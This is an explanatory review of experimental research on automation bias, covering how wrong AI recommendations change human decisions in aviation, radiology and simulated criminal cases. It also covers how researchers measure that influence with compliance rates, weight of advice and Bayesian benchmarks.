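# How wrong AI advice changes human decisions when the person has the final say: the experimental evidence and its limits

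## What the experiments ask and how they measure influence

Courts, hospitals and public agencies use software that assesses a case and recommends a decision, but a person has the final say. The software may estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, or mark a suspicious patch on a scan, and an official or doctor then accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation. Researchers and lawmakers call this arrangement a human in the loop. As Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) describe it in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, the person is meant to supervise the system and correct its errors, so that the final decision is better than the system's own. The arrangement also has a legal purpose, because a court can hold a human expert to account but not an algorithm, as Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond AI advice*. They also note that the European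 Union's AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses.

All of this depends on the person judging well when the machine is wrong. The experiments test whether wrong advice still changes people's decisions when they are free to reject it. Researchers give people wrong-advice cases, in which the machine's advice contradicts the correct answer or the evidence shown, and record what they decide.

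The experiments look for automation bias, the tendency to give an automated system's output too much weight and contrary information too little. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define it in much the same way in the *International AI Safety Report*. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, describe it more briefly as a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. The mention of contrary information matters. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that available counter-evidence is part of the concept. In their example, a pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction shows automation bias if the flight instruments visibly disagree with it, but not if nothing contradicts it. An experimenter therefore has to supply counter-evidence as well as bad advice.

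People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means giving a machine's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. Researchers cannot detect it in an experiment that contains only wrong advice, because every rejection of that advice looks like good judgement.

### The simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment, an aviation study, in 1999. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) described it as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail.

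Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the correct button for each of 100 events, which occurred when their aircraft symbol passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, a panel that announced events and told them which action to take. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty directions. They also told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate, and these stayed on the same screen so that students could check the aid against them.

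The aid was designed to fail on 12 of the 100 events. On six of them, it gave no alert even though the gauges or the map showed that a response was needed. A student who then did nothing made an omission error, which means missing a problem because the automated system did not report it. On the other six, the aid directed students to take an action that the gauges or the map contradicted. A student who took that action made a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice despite available information that contradicts it.

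Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Of the six false directives, the aided students carried out 3.92 on average, which is 65%; one student carried out none of them, and 23% carried out all six. (Skitka's discussion section also credits the aided students with 65% accuracy on the unannounced events. Her own mean implies 59%, so the figure looks like a slip.)

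The aid nevertheless improved the total score. Aided students responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events and unaided students to 83.68. On the 12 events where the aid failed, aided students got 5.6 right and unaided students 11.8. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 83.0 and 71.9 for the 88 events where the aid worked. An airline that looked only at total scores would have bought the aid, perhaps with good reason, without knowing that it also introduced a new kind of error.

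The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that about 82% of its directives were correct when 94% were, yet they followed most of the false ones. Professional pilots showed a similar gap between opinion and behaviour in a related simulation described by Aviation Today. Nearly all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, although they could have checked five other indicators of fire. They then stated on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. This gap is a good reason to measure what people do separately from what they say about their trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, also concludes that measurements of trust do not show whether people rely on a system when they should.

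Later research adopted the cockpit experiment's distinctions more than its error rates, which came from undergraduates earning course credit and using an alarm panel that nobody would now call AI. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found that imperfect decision aids lead to both omission and commission errors. Researchers dispute whether people make these errors because they are saving effort or because they trust the aid too much. Most of the later experiments use a machine that always gives an answer, so most of the errors in them are commission errors.

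### What each comparison isolates

The simplest design gives advice to one group and none to another. The difference between the groups is the effect of having the machine at all, including any change in how closely people watch. Without the unaided group, it is hard to tell how many errors the machine caused. In a 1992 flight-simulator study described by Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did so, but so did 25% of the pilots using a traditional checklist. The automated checklist therefore accounts for 50 percentage points of the 75% error rate, and the other 25 points of error would probably have occurred without it.

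A second design varies whether the advice is correct, usually by giving each participant both correct and wrong advice. This isolates discrimination, the ability to tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why both kinds of trial are necessary. The AI in that experiment was wrong in a quarter of the trials, and participants saw its advice through interfaces of differing richness. With one interface they followed correct advice in 67.8% of cases and wrong advice in 56.2%. With another the figures were 77.4% and 64.6%. The first interface made people follow less advice of both kinds, and the gap between good and bad advice stayed at about 12 points. If the experiment had included only wrong advice, that interface would have seemed to make people more careful. Across the whole experiment, participants overrode the AI, meaning they departed from its recommendation,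 in 30.5% of trials. Two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice, so a high override rate is poor evidence that oversight is working.

Combining the two comparisons shows how much advice helps when it is right and harms when it is wrong. Berger and colleagues did this with ten datasets, from skin-cancer diagnosis to predictions of rearrest, containing more than 41,000 human decisions. Their estimates imply that advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 where the AI was wrong. Since the AI was right 77% of the time, advice improved accuracy on average, but it made decisions about the patients and defendants in the other 23% of cases less accurate.

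Neither comparison shows which people the advice influenced. To find out, researchers ask each person for an answer, show the advice, and ask again. The first answer lets them distinguish people whom the advice misled from those who would have made the same mistake alone. Psychologists had long used this method to study advice between people, calling one the "judge" and the other the "advisor", and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how AI researchers adopted it. The method is now the usual one. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for answers before and after the advice and 4 presented the task and advice together, with some doing both.

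Comparing responses to wrong and correct advice can show whether people who resist wrong advice are being vigilant. In the data of Berger and colleagues, people whose first answer was right kept it in 80% of cases after receiving wrong advice from the AI. But people whose first answer was wrong also kept it in 66% of cases after receiving correct advice. Much of the resistance to wrong advice seems to have been attachment to a first opinion, which kept people from accepting good advice just as much.

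The before-and-after design may understate how much wrong advice influences people who would not normally record an answer first. Writing down an answer may strengthen a person's commitment to it, and officials who use such systems normally see the recommendation first, as Agudo and colleagues note. One way to weaken this commitment is to separate the two answers in time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images and then repeat the task with AI predictions two weeks later. This adds noise, because a doctor who looks at the same image twice may give two different estimates even without advice.

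### Four measures and their denominators

Compliance means adopting the machine's answer as one's own final answer. The wrong-advice follow rate is the share of wrong-advice cases in which the person complies. The 65% figure for false directives in the cockpit is one such rate.

Change of answer measures how often people replace their first answer with the AI's, so the experiment must collect a first answer. Papers define this measure differently. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) computes a switch rate only over cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) defines its switch fraction as the proportion of cases in which participants changed their answer to match the AI, and its stated definition does not include that restriction. It also reports an agreement fraction, the proportion of final answers that match the AI's for whatever reason.

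An invented example shows how much the measured influence depends on the calculation. An AI gives wrong advice in 100 cases, each with two possible answers. The person's first answer is already wrong, and so matches the AI's, in 30 cases, and is right in the other 70. After seeing the advice, people switch to the wrong answer in 14 of those 70 cases and change nothing else. The final answer now matches the AI's in 44 cases, so the wrong-advice follow rate is 44%. The rate of change is 20% of the 70 disagreements, or 14% of all 100 cases. All three percentages are correct, and a newspaper could report any of them as the share of people the AI misled. The advice did damage in only 14 cases, because the other 30 answers were already wrong. When two studies appear to disagree about the strength of automation bias, the first thing to compare is their denominators.

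These measures treat an answer as either the machine's or the person's own. Many judgements lie on a scale, such as the probability that a defendant is guilty or will commit another offence, and there a person can go part of the way. Weight of advice records how far, as a fraction of the distance between the first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

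Suppose someone puts a defendant's chance of reoffending at 20%, sees a machine's estimate of 80%, and settles on 35%. The weight of advice is (35 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 15/60 = 0.25, meaning the person moved a quarter of the way toward the machine's estimate. A value of 0 means the advice had no effect on the answer, and 1 means the person adopted it fully. A negative value means the person moved away from the advice, and a value above 1 means they went beyond it.

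Rosbach and colleagues list the weaknesses of the measure. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. Many researchers also cut off values below 0 and above 1, which can distort the average. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards outside advice, although moving half way would generally be sensible if the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. A weight of 0.25 therefore does not by itself show bias. If the defendant's true risk was 40%, moving from 20% to 35% made the estimate more accurate. The same weight counts as harm only in cases where the advice is wrong.

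The example also shows how advice can influence a person who does not comply with it. This person's answer counts as resistance under a compliance measure, since 35 is far from 80. But if the authority treats everyone above 30% as high risk, the defendant has changed category. Advice can have a similar effect when the answers are coarser. In the simulated court cases of Agudo and colleagues, only 25 of 150 participants adopted a wrong AI assessment, yet participants who had already seen it judged less accurately than those who had not. Psychologists use the term anchoring for the influence of a value seen first on a later judgement, and studies that record only compliance do not measure it.

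### Why researchers plant the errors

Each of these measures requires someone to know which advice was wrong, which is often impossible in ordinary use. If an agency's officials accepted 95 of every 100 recommendations, they may have been negligent or the recommendations may have been good, and nobody can tell which from the agency's records alone. The outcome may not be known for years, or ever. For example, nobody finds out whether a prisoner who was denied parole would have reoffended if released.

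Researchers can plant errors in the advice, which is easy when the AI is simulated. Agudo and colleagues used no real system, so they could control the appearance and format of the advice and place each mistake where the evidence clearly pointed the other way. A real model offers less control. Its errors may cluster on hard cases, where people also tend to go wrong unaided, and this makes it hard to separate the influence of the advice from the difficulty of the case. Real models are still more common in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, of which 15 used an actual AI and 7 a simulated one. Researchers who use a real model can still decide how often the advice will be wrong by selecting cases with known answers. *Adjust for Trust*, for instance, drew sequences of 30 problems on which its AI assistants were right 71% or 64% of the time.

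Experimenters choose the error rate and the order in which errors appear. The cockpit aid failed on 12 events in 100, and the AI in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* failed on one trial in four. A participant who sees an obvious mistake every few minutes has reason to grow suspicious, while an official whose system errs once in several hundred cases gets far less practice at catching errors.

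## Why a person with the last word may still follow a wrong machine

A planted error can show that advice changed a decision, but not why. Researchers have proposed four main explanations. The person may start from the machine's answer and adjust too little, may not check the answer, may believe the machine knows better, or may not want to be responsible for rejecting its advice. Several of these can apply to the same person at once, but it helps to separate them because a remedy for one may be useless against another. Clearer evidence, for example, won't change the decision of an official who already thinks the recommendation is wrong but follows it to avoid blame.

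### Anchoring, effort, trust and blame

Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number pulls people's later estimates towards it (cited in Rosbach and colleagues). If this kind of anchoring is at work, an official who reads a risk score before opening the file should end up closer to the score than one who reads the file first, even if both study the file with equal care and neither thinks highly of the software. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) cites two studies in which people followed a recommendation more closely when they saw it at the start than when they saw it after giving a provisional judgement. However, this difference could also arise because people feel committed to an answer they have already given.

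A strong influence from the AI's advice is also not proof of anchoring. In Rosbach and colleagues' tumour-cell study, the AI's prediction influenced the experts' final estimates almost as much as their own first estimates did, and its influence grew under time pressure. The researchers interpret this as a moderate anchoring effect, but a person who sensibly averaged two independent estimates would produce much the same figures. Time pressure also made the experts' unaided estimates worse, which gave them some reason to rely on the AI more. A cleaner test of anchoring would be to show people a number they know is uninformative, because someone averaging sensibly would ignore it.

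The second explanation is that people save effort by not checking. Parasuraman and Manzey's account in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* centres on attention. They found that people become complacent about an automated aid when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The students in Skitka's cockpit, busy with their joysticks, were in this position. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

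If people follow wrong advice to save effort, they should do so more when they are busy or when the advice is hard to check, and their clicks and reading time should show that they skipped the contrary evidence. Findings on workload are mixed, and Rosbach and colleagues cite some research in which time pressure made people depend on automation more and some in which it made them depend on it less. Automation bias also appears when people have only one task, perhaps because the machine's answer is hard to verify. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found more direct support for the effort explanation in an online fact-checking experiment, where people put in less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction.

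A person can also examine the contrary evidence and decide that the machine probably knows something they don't. If this is why people follow advice, they should follow it more when they think the machine is more accurate, and less when they trust themselves more. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Lee and Moray that found such a trade-off between trust in automation and self-confidence. They also found that experts with more experience, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, depended less on the AI. But belief in the machine's superiority cannot be the whole explanation, because the cockpit students underestimated their aid's accuracy and still followed most of its false directives.

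A person's sense of responsibility could lead them to follow wrong advice in two ways. They may feel that they share responsibility with the machine and take less care. Or they may feel fully responsible and expect more blame for an error if they rejected the machine's advice. Making officials personally answerable for the outcome should reduce carelessness due to shared responsibility. If they fear blame, the effect depends on what their superiors ask about. An authority that requires written justification for every override but not for agreement gives its officials a reason to follow advice they doubt. Fear of blame should also be weaker in an anonymous online experiment than in a court, so experiments may miss much of it.

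### When an error against the advice costs more

McLaughlin and Spiess built a mathematical model of this last possibility, which they call recommendation-dependent preferences. In one of their examples, a judge must either release a defendant before trial or detain them. The judge has private information, such as how the defendant answered questions in court. The algorithm has its own information, drawn from many past cases, and recommends release or detention.

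The judge can make two kinds of error. Let D be the cost of detaining someone who would have caused no trouble, and R the cost of releasing someone who then commits a crime or misses court. A judge who wants to keep the expected cost as low as possible releases the defendant if

probability of trouble ≤ D / (D + R)

With invented values of D = 1 and R = 3, the threshold is 1/4, so the judge releases anyone whose risk is 25% or less.

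Now suppose the algorithm recommends detention. If the judge releases the defendant anyway and it goes badly, the judge pays an extra personal cost E, perhaps in the form of an audit or a hostile headline. The threshold falls to

D / (D + R + E)

With E = 3, it is 1/7, or about 14%. A judge who puts a defendant's risk at 20% would have released them had there been no recommendation, but now detains them. The judge's belief about the defendant and the danger to the public are the same in both cases, but releasing the defendant is now riskier for the judge.

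A recommendation to release can have the opposite effect. If wrongly detaining someone against that recommendation carries an extra personal penalty of 1, the risk threshold for detention rises from 25% to 40%, and the judge releases a defendant with a 30% risk whom they would otherwise have detained.

A recommendation can also change the judge's estimate of the risk, and often it should, because the algorithm has information that the judge lacks. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore distinguish two ways advice affects decisions. It can change what the person believes, which improves decisions if the person interprets the advice correctly. It can also change how much risk the person will accept, which makes decisions worse for everyone else. Researchers cannot separate these effects if they record only the final choice. They can partly separate them by also asking for an estimate of the risk.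 If the choice changes but the estimate doesn't, the advice has changed how much risk the person will accept.

McLaughlin and Spiess show that the extra cost can arise even without an institution. It also follows from loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, if people judge outcomes against the recommended option. If losses count double, the extra costs in the example are exactly 3 and 1. Loss aversion could therefore affect laboratory participants who have no superior to fear.

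Institutions may well penalise mistakes that come from too much caution less than mistakes that come from too little. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test risks little, but one who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may face a malpractice suit. A judge who detains a harmless defendant may face no scrutiny, because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released. If people follow wrong advice because they fear blame, it should influence them more when it recommends the cautious option than when it recommends the risky one. Experimenters can test this only if they include both kinds of wrong advice.

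The effect should also be larger in uncertain cases. In the main version of the model, someone who is sure of the right answer doesn't fear making an error and ignores the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a variant that penalizes any departure from the advice, whatever the outcome. In that variant, a person may follow a recommendation they know is wrong, as could happen when overriding it means filling out a tedious form.

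Under the model, a higher personal cost always makes people follow the advice more closely and never improves their decisions. In some settings, giving any recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none, so McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that designers sometimes withhold one. These results are theorems, and their relevance depends on whether real decision-makers behave as the model assumes. The theorems also assume that judges start with the right view of the two basic costs. If a judge is far too ready to detain people, pressure to follow a well-designed algorithm could improve that judge's decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess present no data of their own, but they cite Alex Albright's finding that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks in real bail decisions.

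### When following wrong advice is sensible

None of the four explanations establishes whether the person made a mistake in reasoning. Someone who follows wrong advice reaches the wrong answer but may have had good reason to follow it.

The table compares two hypothetical pairs, each a person and an adviser answering a question with two possible answers. In the first pair, the person is right 65% of the time and the adviser 80%. In the second, the person is right 90% of the time and the adviser 66%. Errors within each pair are independent, meaning that the adviser is no more likely to be wrong when the person is.

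| Out of 1,000 cases | Person 65%, adviser 80% | Person 90%, adviser 66% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 520 | 594 |
| Only the adviser right | 280 | 66 |
| Only the person right | 130 | 306 |
| Both wrong | 70 | 34 |
| Adviser right when they disagree | 280 of 410 (68%) | 66 of 372 (18%) |

In the first pair, the adviser is right in 68% of disagreements. A person who knows nothing else about each case should always follow the advice, which raises their score from 650 correct answers to 800. But they then follow all 200 pieces of wrong advice, including 130 in cases they would have got right alone. Their wrong-advice follow rate is 100%, and an experiment using only those 200 cases would make them look strongly biased.

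For the second pair, always following the adviser would be a serious mistake. The adviser is right in only 18% of disagreements, and the person's correct answers would fall from 900 to 660. The wrong-advice follow rate would again be 100%, so it can't be used to tell whether a person was right to defer.

With two possible answers, the adviser's accuracy minus the person's always equals the share of cases only the adviser gets right minus the share only the person gets right. Whoever is more accurate overall is therefore right in most of the disagreements, even if the two tend to make the same errors, though shared errors would change the percentages here.

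People usually know more than these averages, though. Suppose the person from the first pair meets a case where the evidence is so plain that they would be right 95% of the time. If the adviser's accuracy on such cases is still 80%, the person is now right in 83% of disagreements and should keep their own answer. Experimenters often plant wrong advice in cases like this, where the evidence clearly contradicts it. A participant who understands that evidence has much less reason to follow the advice than their average accuracy would suggest.

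Participants' decisions also depend on what they have reason to believe about the adviser. If an experimenter describes a system as highly accurate and then makes it wrong in half the cases, participants who follow its first few errors are responding sensibly to what they were told. The cockpit experiment was fairer in this respect, because the students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges could not. But checking the gauges took attention away from the tracking task, and only six of the aid's 94 directives were false, so a student who verified every one would have caught one error for about every 16 checks. That effort would be worthwhile in a real aircraft, but perhaps not for a student earning course credit.

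Wrong-advice cases can therefore prove that advice influenced people, provided there is an unaided group or an answer given before the advice to compare with. Showing bias also requires a benchmark for how much weight the advice deserved, given what the person knew. But human oversight can fail without any bias. In the first pair, the person who always defers reasons well but catches none of the adviser's 200 errors. Their decisions are the same as the machine's would have been alone, so an agency that employs them as a safeguard gets no added protection.

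### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

The same person could go wrong by trusting themselves too much. If they kept their own answer in every disagreement, they would make 150 more errors per 1,000 cases than if they always deferred. This would be algorithm aversion, for which a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues is a standard reference. Research on it has developed alongside research on "algorithm appreciation" and over-reliance. Findings of all three do not necessarily conflict, because how much weight advice deserves depends on its accuracy and who receives it.

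Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, built the kind of benchmark that most wrong-advice experiments lack. They asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays of past patients and estimate the probability that each of several conditions was present. Each radiologist assessed some cases with an AI's probability estimates and others without. The researchers also varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

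The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. With its help, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The AI helped them when it predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and made them less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. They took about 4% longer per patient with the AI than without it, so there was little sign that they were using it to save effort.

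To find out how much weight the AI deserved, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Their model can be written as

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. Someone who follows Bayes' rule gives full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and their own reading (d = 1), as long as the AI term counts only what the AI adds to that reading. In the version that fitted the data best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave their own reading almost full weight and the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it would get under Bayes' rule.

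In a hypothetical case, a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives a prediction that is six times as likely when the condition is present as when it is absent, and this evidence does not overlap with the radiologist's own. Under Bayes' rule, the odds become 6 to 4, or a 60% chance. With the estimated weights, the radiologist ends up at about 32%. That move towards the AI is much too small if the prediction was sound, but an experimenter who had planted the prediction as an error would count the move as harmful influence.

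Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm from uncertain AI predictions to radiologists treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. A radiologist who has already noticed a faint shadow may take a moderate probability from the AI as a second piece of evidence when it largely reflects the same shadow. When the AI's predicted probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, whereas under Bayes' rule they would have lowered them. Radiologists also gave the AI too little weight, but Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone who makes only this mistake still benefits from AI assistance, just less than they could.

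The person who is right 65% of the time and the adviser who is right 80% of the time illustrate this second mistake. If their errors are independent, they are right 88% of the time when they agree. If the person is right only when the adviser is also right, that figure falls to 76%. A person who wrongly assumes independence will therefore be too confident whenever the two agree.

The same radiologists thus generally gave the AI too little weight but still let it mislead them in some cases. The finding of underweighting is fairly robust, since all three versions of the model estimated a lower weight on the AI than on the radiologist's own reading. In the version that assumed radiologists took full account of the overlap, the weight on the AI (b) rose to 0.53, and the weight on their own reading (d) was 1.02. Individual weights differed widely, however, and about 48% of the radiologists became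 more accurate with the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether fear of blame could explain how radiologists responded to AI, and found that this explanation fitted the data less well. A radiologist worried about liability might raise an estimate when the AI gave a higher probability of disease, but refuse to lower it when the AI gave a lower one. But radiologists in the study did lower their estimates on average when the AI rated a condition as very unlikely. The cases were past patients, though, so no participant risked a lawsuit by ruling out a disease.

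Only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI inaccurate when surveyed at the end, so general distrust of it does not seem to have been the main problem. The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggests a different reason. Its participants also responded too little to AI predictions, which the researchers attribute more to participants' overconfidence in their own judgement than to a low opinion of the AI. Yet participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident. People can evidently check less because they have a machine's answer and still give that answer too little weight.

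## The Deusto experiments: judging guilt with a faulty AI assessment

In two online experiments by Agudo and colleagues, people read about an invented crime and a set of witness statements that all pointed the same way, and judged how likely the defendant was to be guilty. In one case out of three, an AI assessment contradicted the witnesses. This task leaves less room for doubt than reading a chest X-ray, which can be ambiguous enough that a radiologist may be right to move towards an AI's reading.

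Agudo and colleagues, from the University of Deusto in Bilbao and Bikolabs in Pamplona, modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system used in Catalonia to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending. RisCanvi shows an official its assessment with one button to confirm it and another to modify it, so the official never has to state a separate judgement. The researchers suspected that this leads officials to anchor on the system's assessment. They tested whether people would decide better if they had to commit to their own judgement before seeing the machine's.

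### How the experiments worked

The witness statements came from ForenPsy, a collection of fictional court cases that the Deusto laboratory built for such research. Álvarez Lafuente's doctoral thesis from the laboratory, *Influencia de los algoritmos de inteligencia artificial en las decisiones humanas* (2025), describes how the team made and tested the collection. It has 15 statements for each of three cases: a homicide, a trespass and a set of threats, all crimes that a Spanish jury can try. The team identified defendants and witnesses only by initials, so that readers could not guess their sex, nationality or class. Sixty people then marked each statement as incriminating or exculpatory. On average, 86% of them gave the intended answer for the homicide statements, 80% for the trespass and 77% for the threats.

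The crimes are fictional, so there is no fact about who committed them. A case therefore has a correct answer only in the sense that most readers understand the testimony the same way, and a participant makes an error by giving a judgment that doesn't match the testimony.

In the first experiment, each participant judged all three cases in random order. For each case they read a description and seven statements, which either all suggested innocence or all suggested guilt. Five of the seven were clear, and Agudo and colleagues added two slightly ambiguous ones for realism. Participants then went through two steps:

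- **Confirm or modify.** They saw the AI's assessment, which was either a high or a low probability of guilt, and pressed a button to confirm or modify it. Anyone who pressed "modify" then picked a high, medium or low probability from a list.
- **Own judgement.** With the AI's assessment off the screen, they picked a high, medium or low probability themselves.

The two groups differed only in the order of two steps. The AI-first group confirmed or modified the AI's assessment and then gave their own judgement, while the judge-first group gave their own judgement first.

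Everyone, including the AI-first group, read the testimony before judging guilt or seeing the AI's assessment. Any anchoring may therefore be weaker here than for an official who sees a risk score before opening the file.

Agudo and colleagues wrote the simulated AI's assessments so that they matched the testimony in each participant's first two cases and contradicted it in the third. The AI was right two times out of three, which they describe as close to the accuracy reported for real systems of this kind. They did not tell participants this figure, because officials who use such systems usually don't know it either. Since the error always came last, participants had already seen two assessments that matched the testimony and had no earlier mistake to make them suspicious.

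### Experiment 1: three cases and three possible answers

The researchers recruited 150 people in Spain through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. They assigned 76 to the AI-first group and 74 to the judge-first group.

In the wrong-advice case, 49 of the 74 people in the judge-first group (66.2%) judged correctly before they saw the AI's assessment. In the AI-first group, who had already seen it, 28 of 76 (36.8%) did. If seeing the assessment first had no effect, a difference this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments.

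Few people in the AI-first group simply adopted the AI's answer. For the confirm-or-modify step, Agudo and colleagues report how many people complied and how many answered correctly. The rest must have chosen "medium", the only other possible answer.

| Answer at the confirm-or-modify step, wrong-advice case | AI-first (76) | Judge-first (74) | All (150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 26 (34.2%) | 32 (43.2%) | 58 (38.7%) |
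| Medium | 35 (46.1%) | 32 (43.2%) | 67 (44.7%) |
| Same as the AI's wrong answer | 15 (19.7%) | 10 (13.5%) | 25 (16.7%) |

Although only 16.7% of people followed the wrong advice, fewer than two in five gave the answer that the testimony supported. Of the 92 people who did not give the correct answer, 67 chose "medium". The follow rate alone can therefore overstate how well people resisted the wrong advice.

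Agudo and colleagues included the "medium" option partly to detect this kind of hesitation. With only two options, the 67 would have had to side with either the witnesses or the AI, which would have hidden their uncertainty. Including "medium" also made the scale match the three risk levels that real systems use.

Counting "medium" as an error makes the accuracy figures look worse, though it is a defensible answer for someone who thinks seven witness statements are not enough to settle a case. Some people probably chose it without any influence from the AI, since 25 of the 74 people in the judge-first group missed the correct answer before seeing the AI's assessment. The paper does not report how many of these 25 chose "medium" and how many chose the opposite verdict, so readers cannot tell from its figures how much of the later hesitation the AI caused. A reanalysis of the public data could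 settle this.

Correct advice helped. In the two cases where the AI agreed with the testimony, 63.2% of the AI-first group judged both correctly after seeing its assessment, compared with 35.1% of the judge-first group, who had not yet seen it. The judge-first figure is lower than the 66.2% who judged the wrong-advice case correctly, also without seeing an AI assessment, mostly because participants had to be right twice to count. If the chance of a correct answer was the same in both cases and one answer did not affect the other, these results imply an accuracy of about 80% per case for the AI-first group and 59% for the judge-first group. Correct advice would then have raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points per case, while wrong advice lowered it by 29.

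### Experiment 2: nine cases and a finer scale

A choice between three answers cannot record a small change of mind, so in the second experiment Agudo and colleagues asked participants to give their own judgements on a scale from 0 (low probability of guilt) to 100 (high probability). The confirm-or-modify step still used the same three categories.

Agudo and colleagues recruited 260 Spanish speakers, mostly from Mexico and Spain, and gave each of them nine cases. Three were the original ForenPsy cases, and the researchers produced the other six with ChatGPT and edited them. They had 52 employees of a technology consultancy rate the statements, then dropped the ambiguous ones and used five clear ones per case. The AI was wrong in three of the nine cases, one for each type of crime, but never in the first case a participant saw. The researchers preregistered their predictions that the AI-first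 group would comply with wrong advice more often and judge less accurately.

The table gives the average guilt ratings. The judge-first group gave these ratings before seeing the AI's assessment, and the AI-first group gave them after seeing it.

| Testimony suggests | AI's assessment of guilt | Judge-first group | AI-first group | Difference, in the AI's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence | High (wrong) | 18.1 | 28.2 | 10.1 |
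| Guilt | Low (wrong) | 79.8 | 70.8 | 9.0 |
| Innocence | Low (correct) | 18.9 | 16.9 | 2.0 |
| Guilt | High (correct) | 77.8 | 81.3 | 3.5 |

Wrong advice moved the average rating by nine or ten points in the AI's direction. The AI-first group still rated defendants as probably innocent when the testimony suggested innocence and probably guilty when it suggested guilt. But the gap between those two average ratings was almost a third smaller after the AI's wrong assessment than without the AI, at 42.6 points compared with 61.7.

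Some participants probably shifted their ratings a long way, and others little or not at all. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary, rose from 15.2 to 22.5 for testimony of innocence and from 15.7 to 21.0 for testimony of guilt. If everyone had moved by ten points, it would have stayed the same.

Correct advice made much less difference, and Agudo and colleagues found neither of the two small improvements statistically significant. They conclude that correct AI support "is not as beneficial as it may seem", whereas wrong support does damage. The evidence for this contrast is weak, because their own analysis also found that the AI-first group separated innocent from guilty defendants more widely after correct advice, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.022).

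Correct advice also had little room to help, because the testimony had already brought people close to the right answer. The AI gave no number, but if "low" means 0 and "high" means 100, wrong advice moved the average rating 12% of the way to the AI's position when the testimony suggested innocence and 11% when it suggested guilt. Correct advice moved it 11% and 16%, respectively. (These percentages compare groups and don't measure how much weight each person gave the advice. They would also change if participants took "low" to mean 20, say.) On this reading, people gave about the same weight to correct and wrong advice, but wrong advice harmed accuracy more than correct advice improved it, because the wrong advice was further from what the testimony had led people to believe.

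The AI-first group may not have given the AI's assessment too much weight. Suppose a participant thinks the AI is right two times out of three and that it uses information other than the testimony. An assessment of high guilt should then double the odds that the defendant is guilty, which raises a probability of 18.1% to about 31%. The group's average was 28.2. Where the testimony suggested guilt, an assessment of low guilt should halve the odds, which lowers 79.8% to about 66%. The group's average was 70.8. Both shifts were slightly smaller than the calculated ones.

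The calculation does not show that participants were unbiased, because they did not know how accurate the AI was. The AI's contrary assessment also deserved much less weight if it was based only on the same five statements they had read. But Agudo and colleagues report telling participants only that an AI system would support them. Without knowing what participants assumed about the AI's sources, we cannot tell whether their response was unreasonable.

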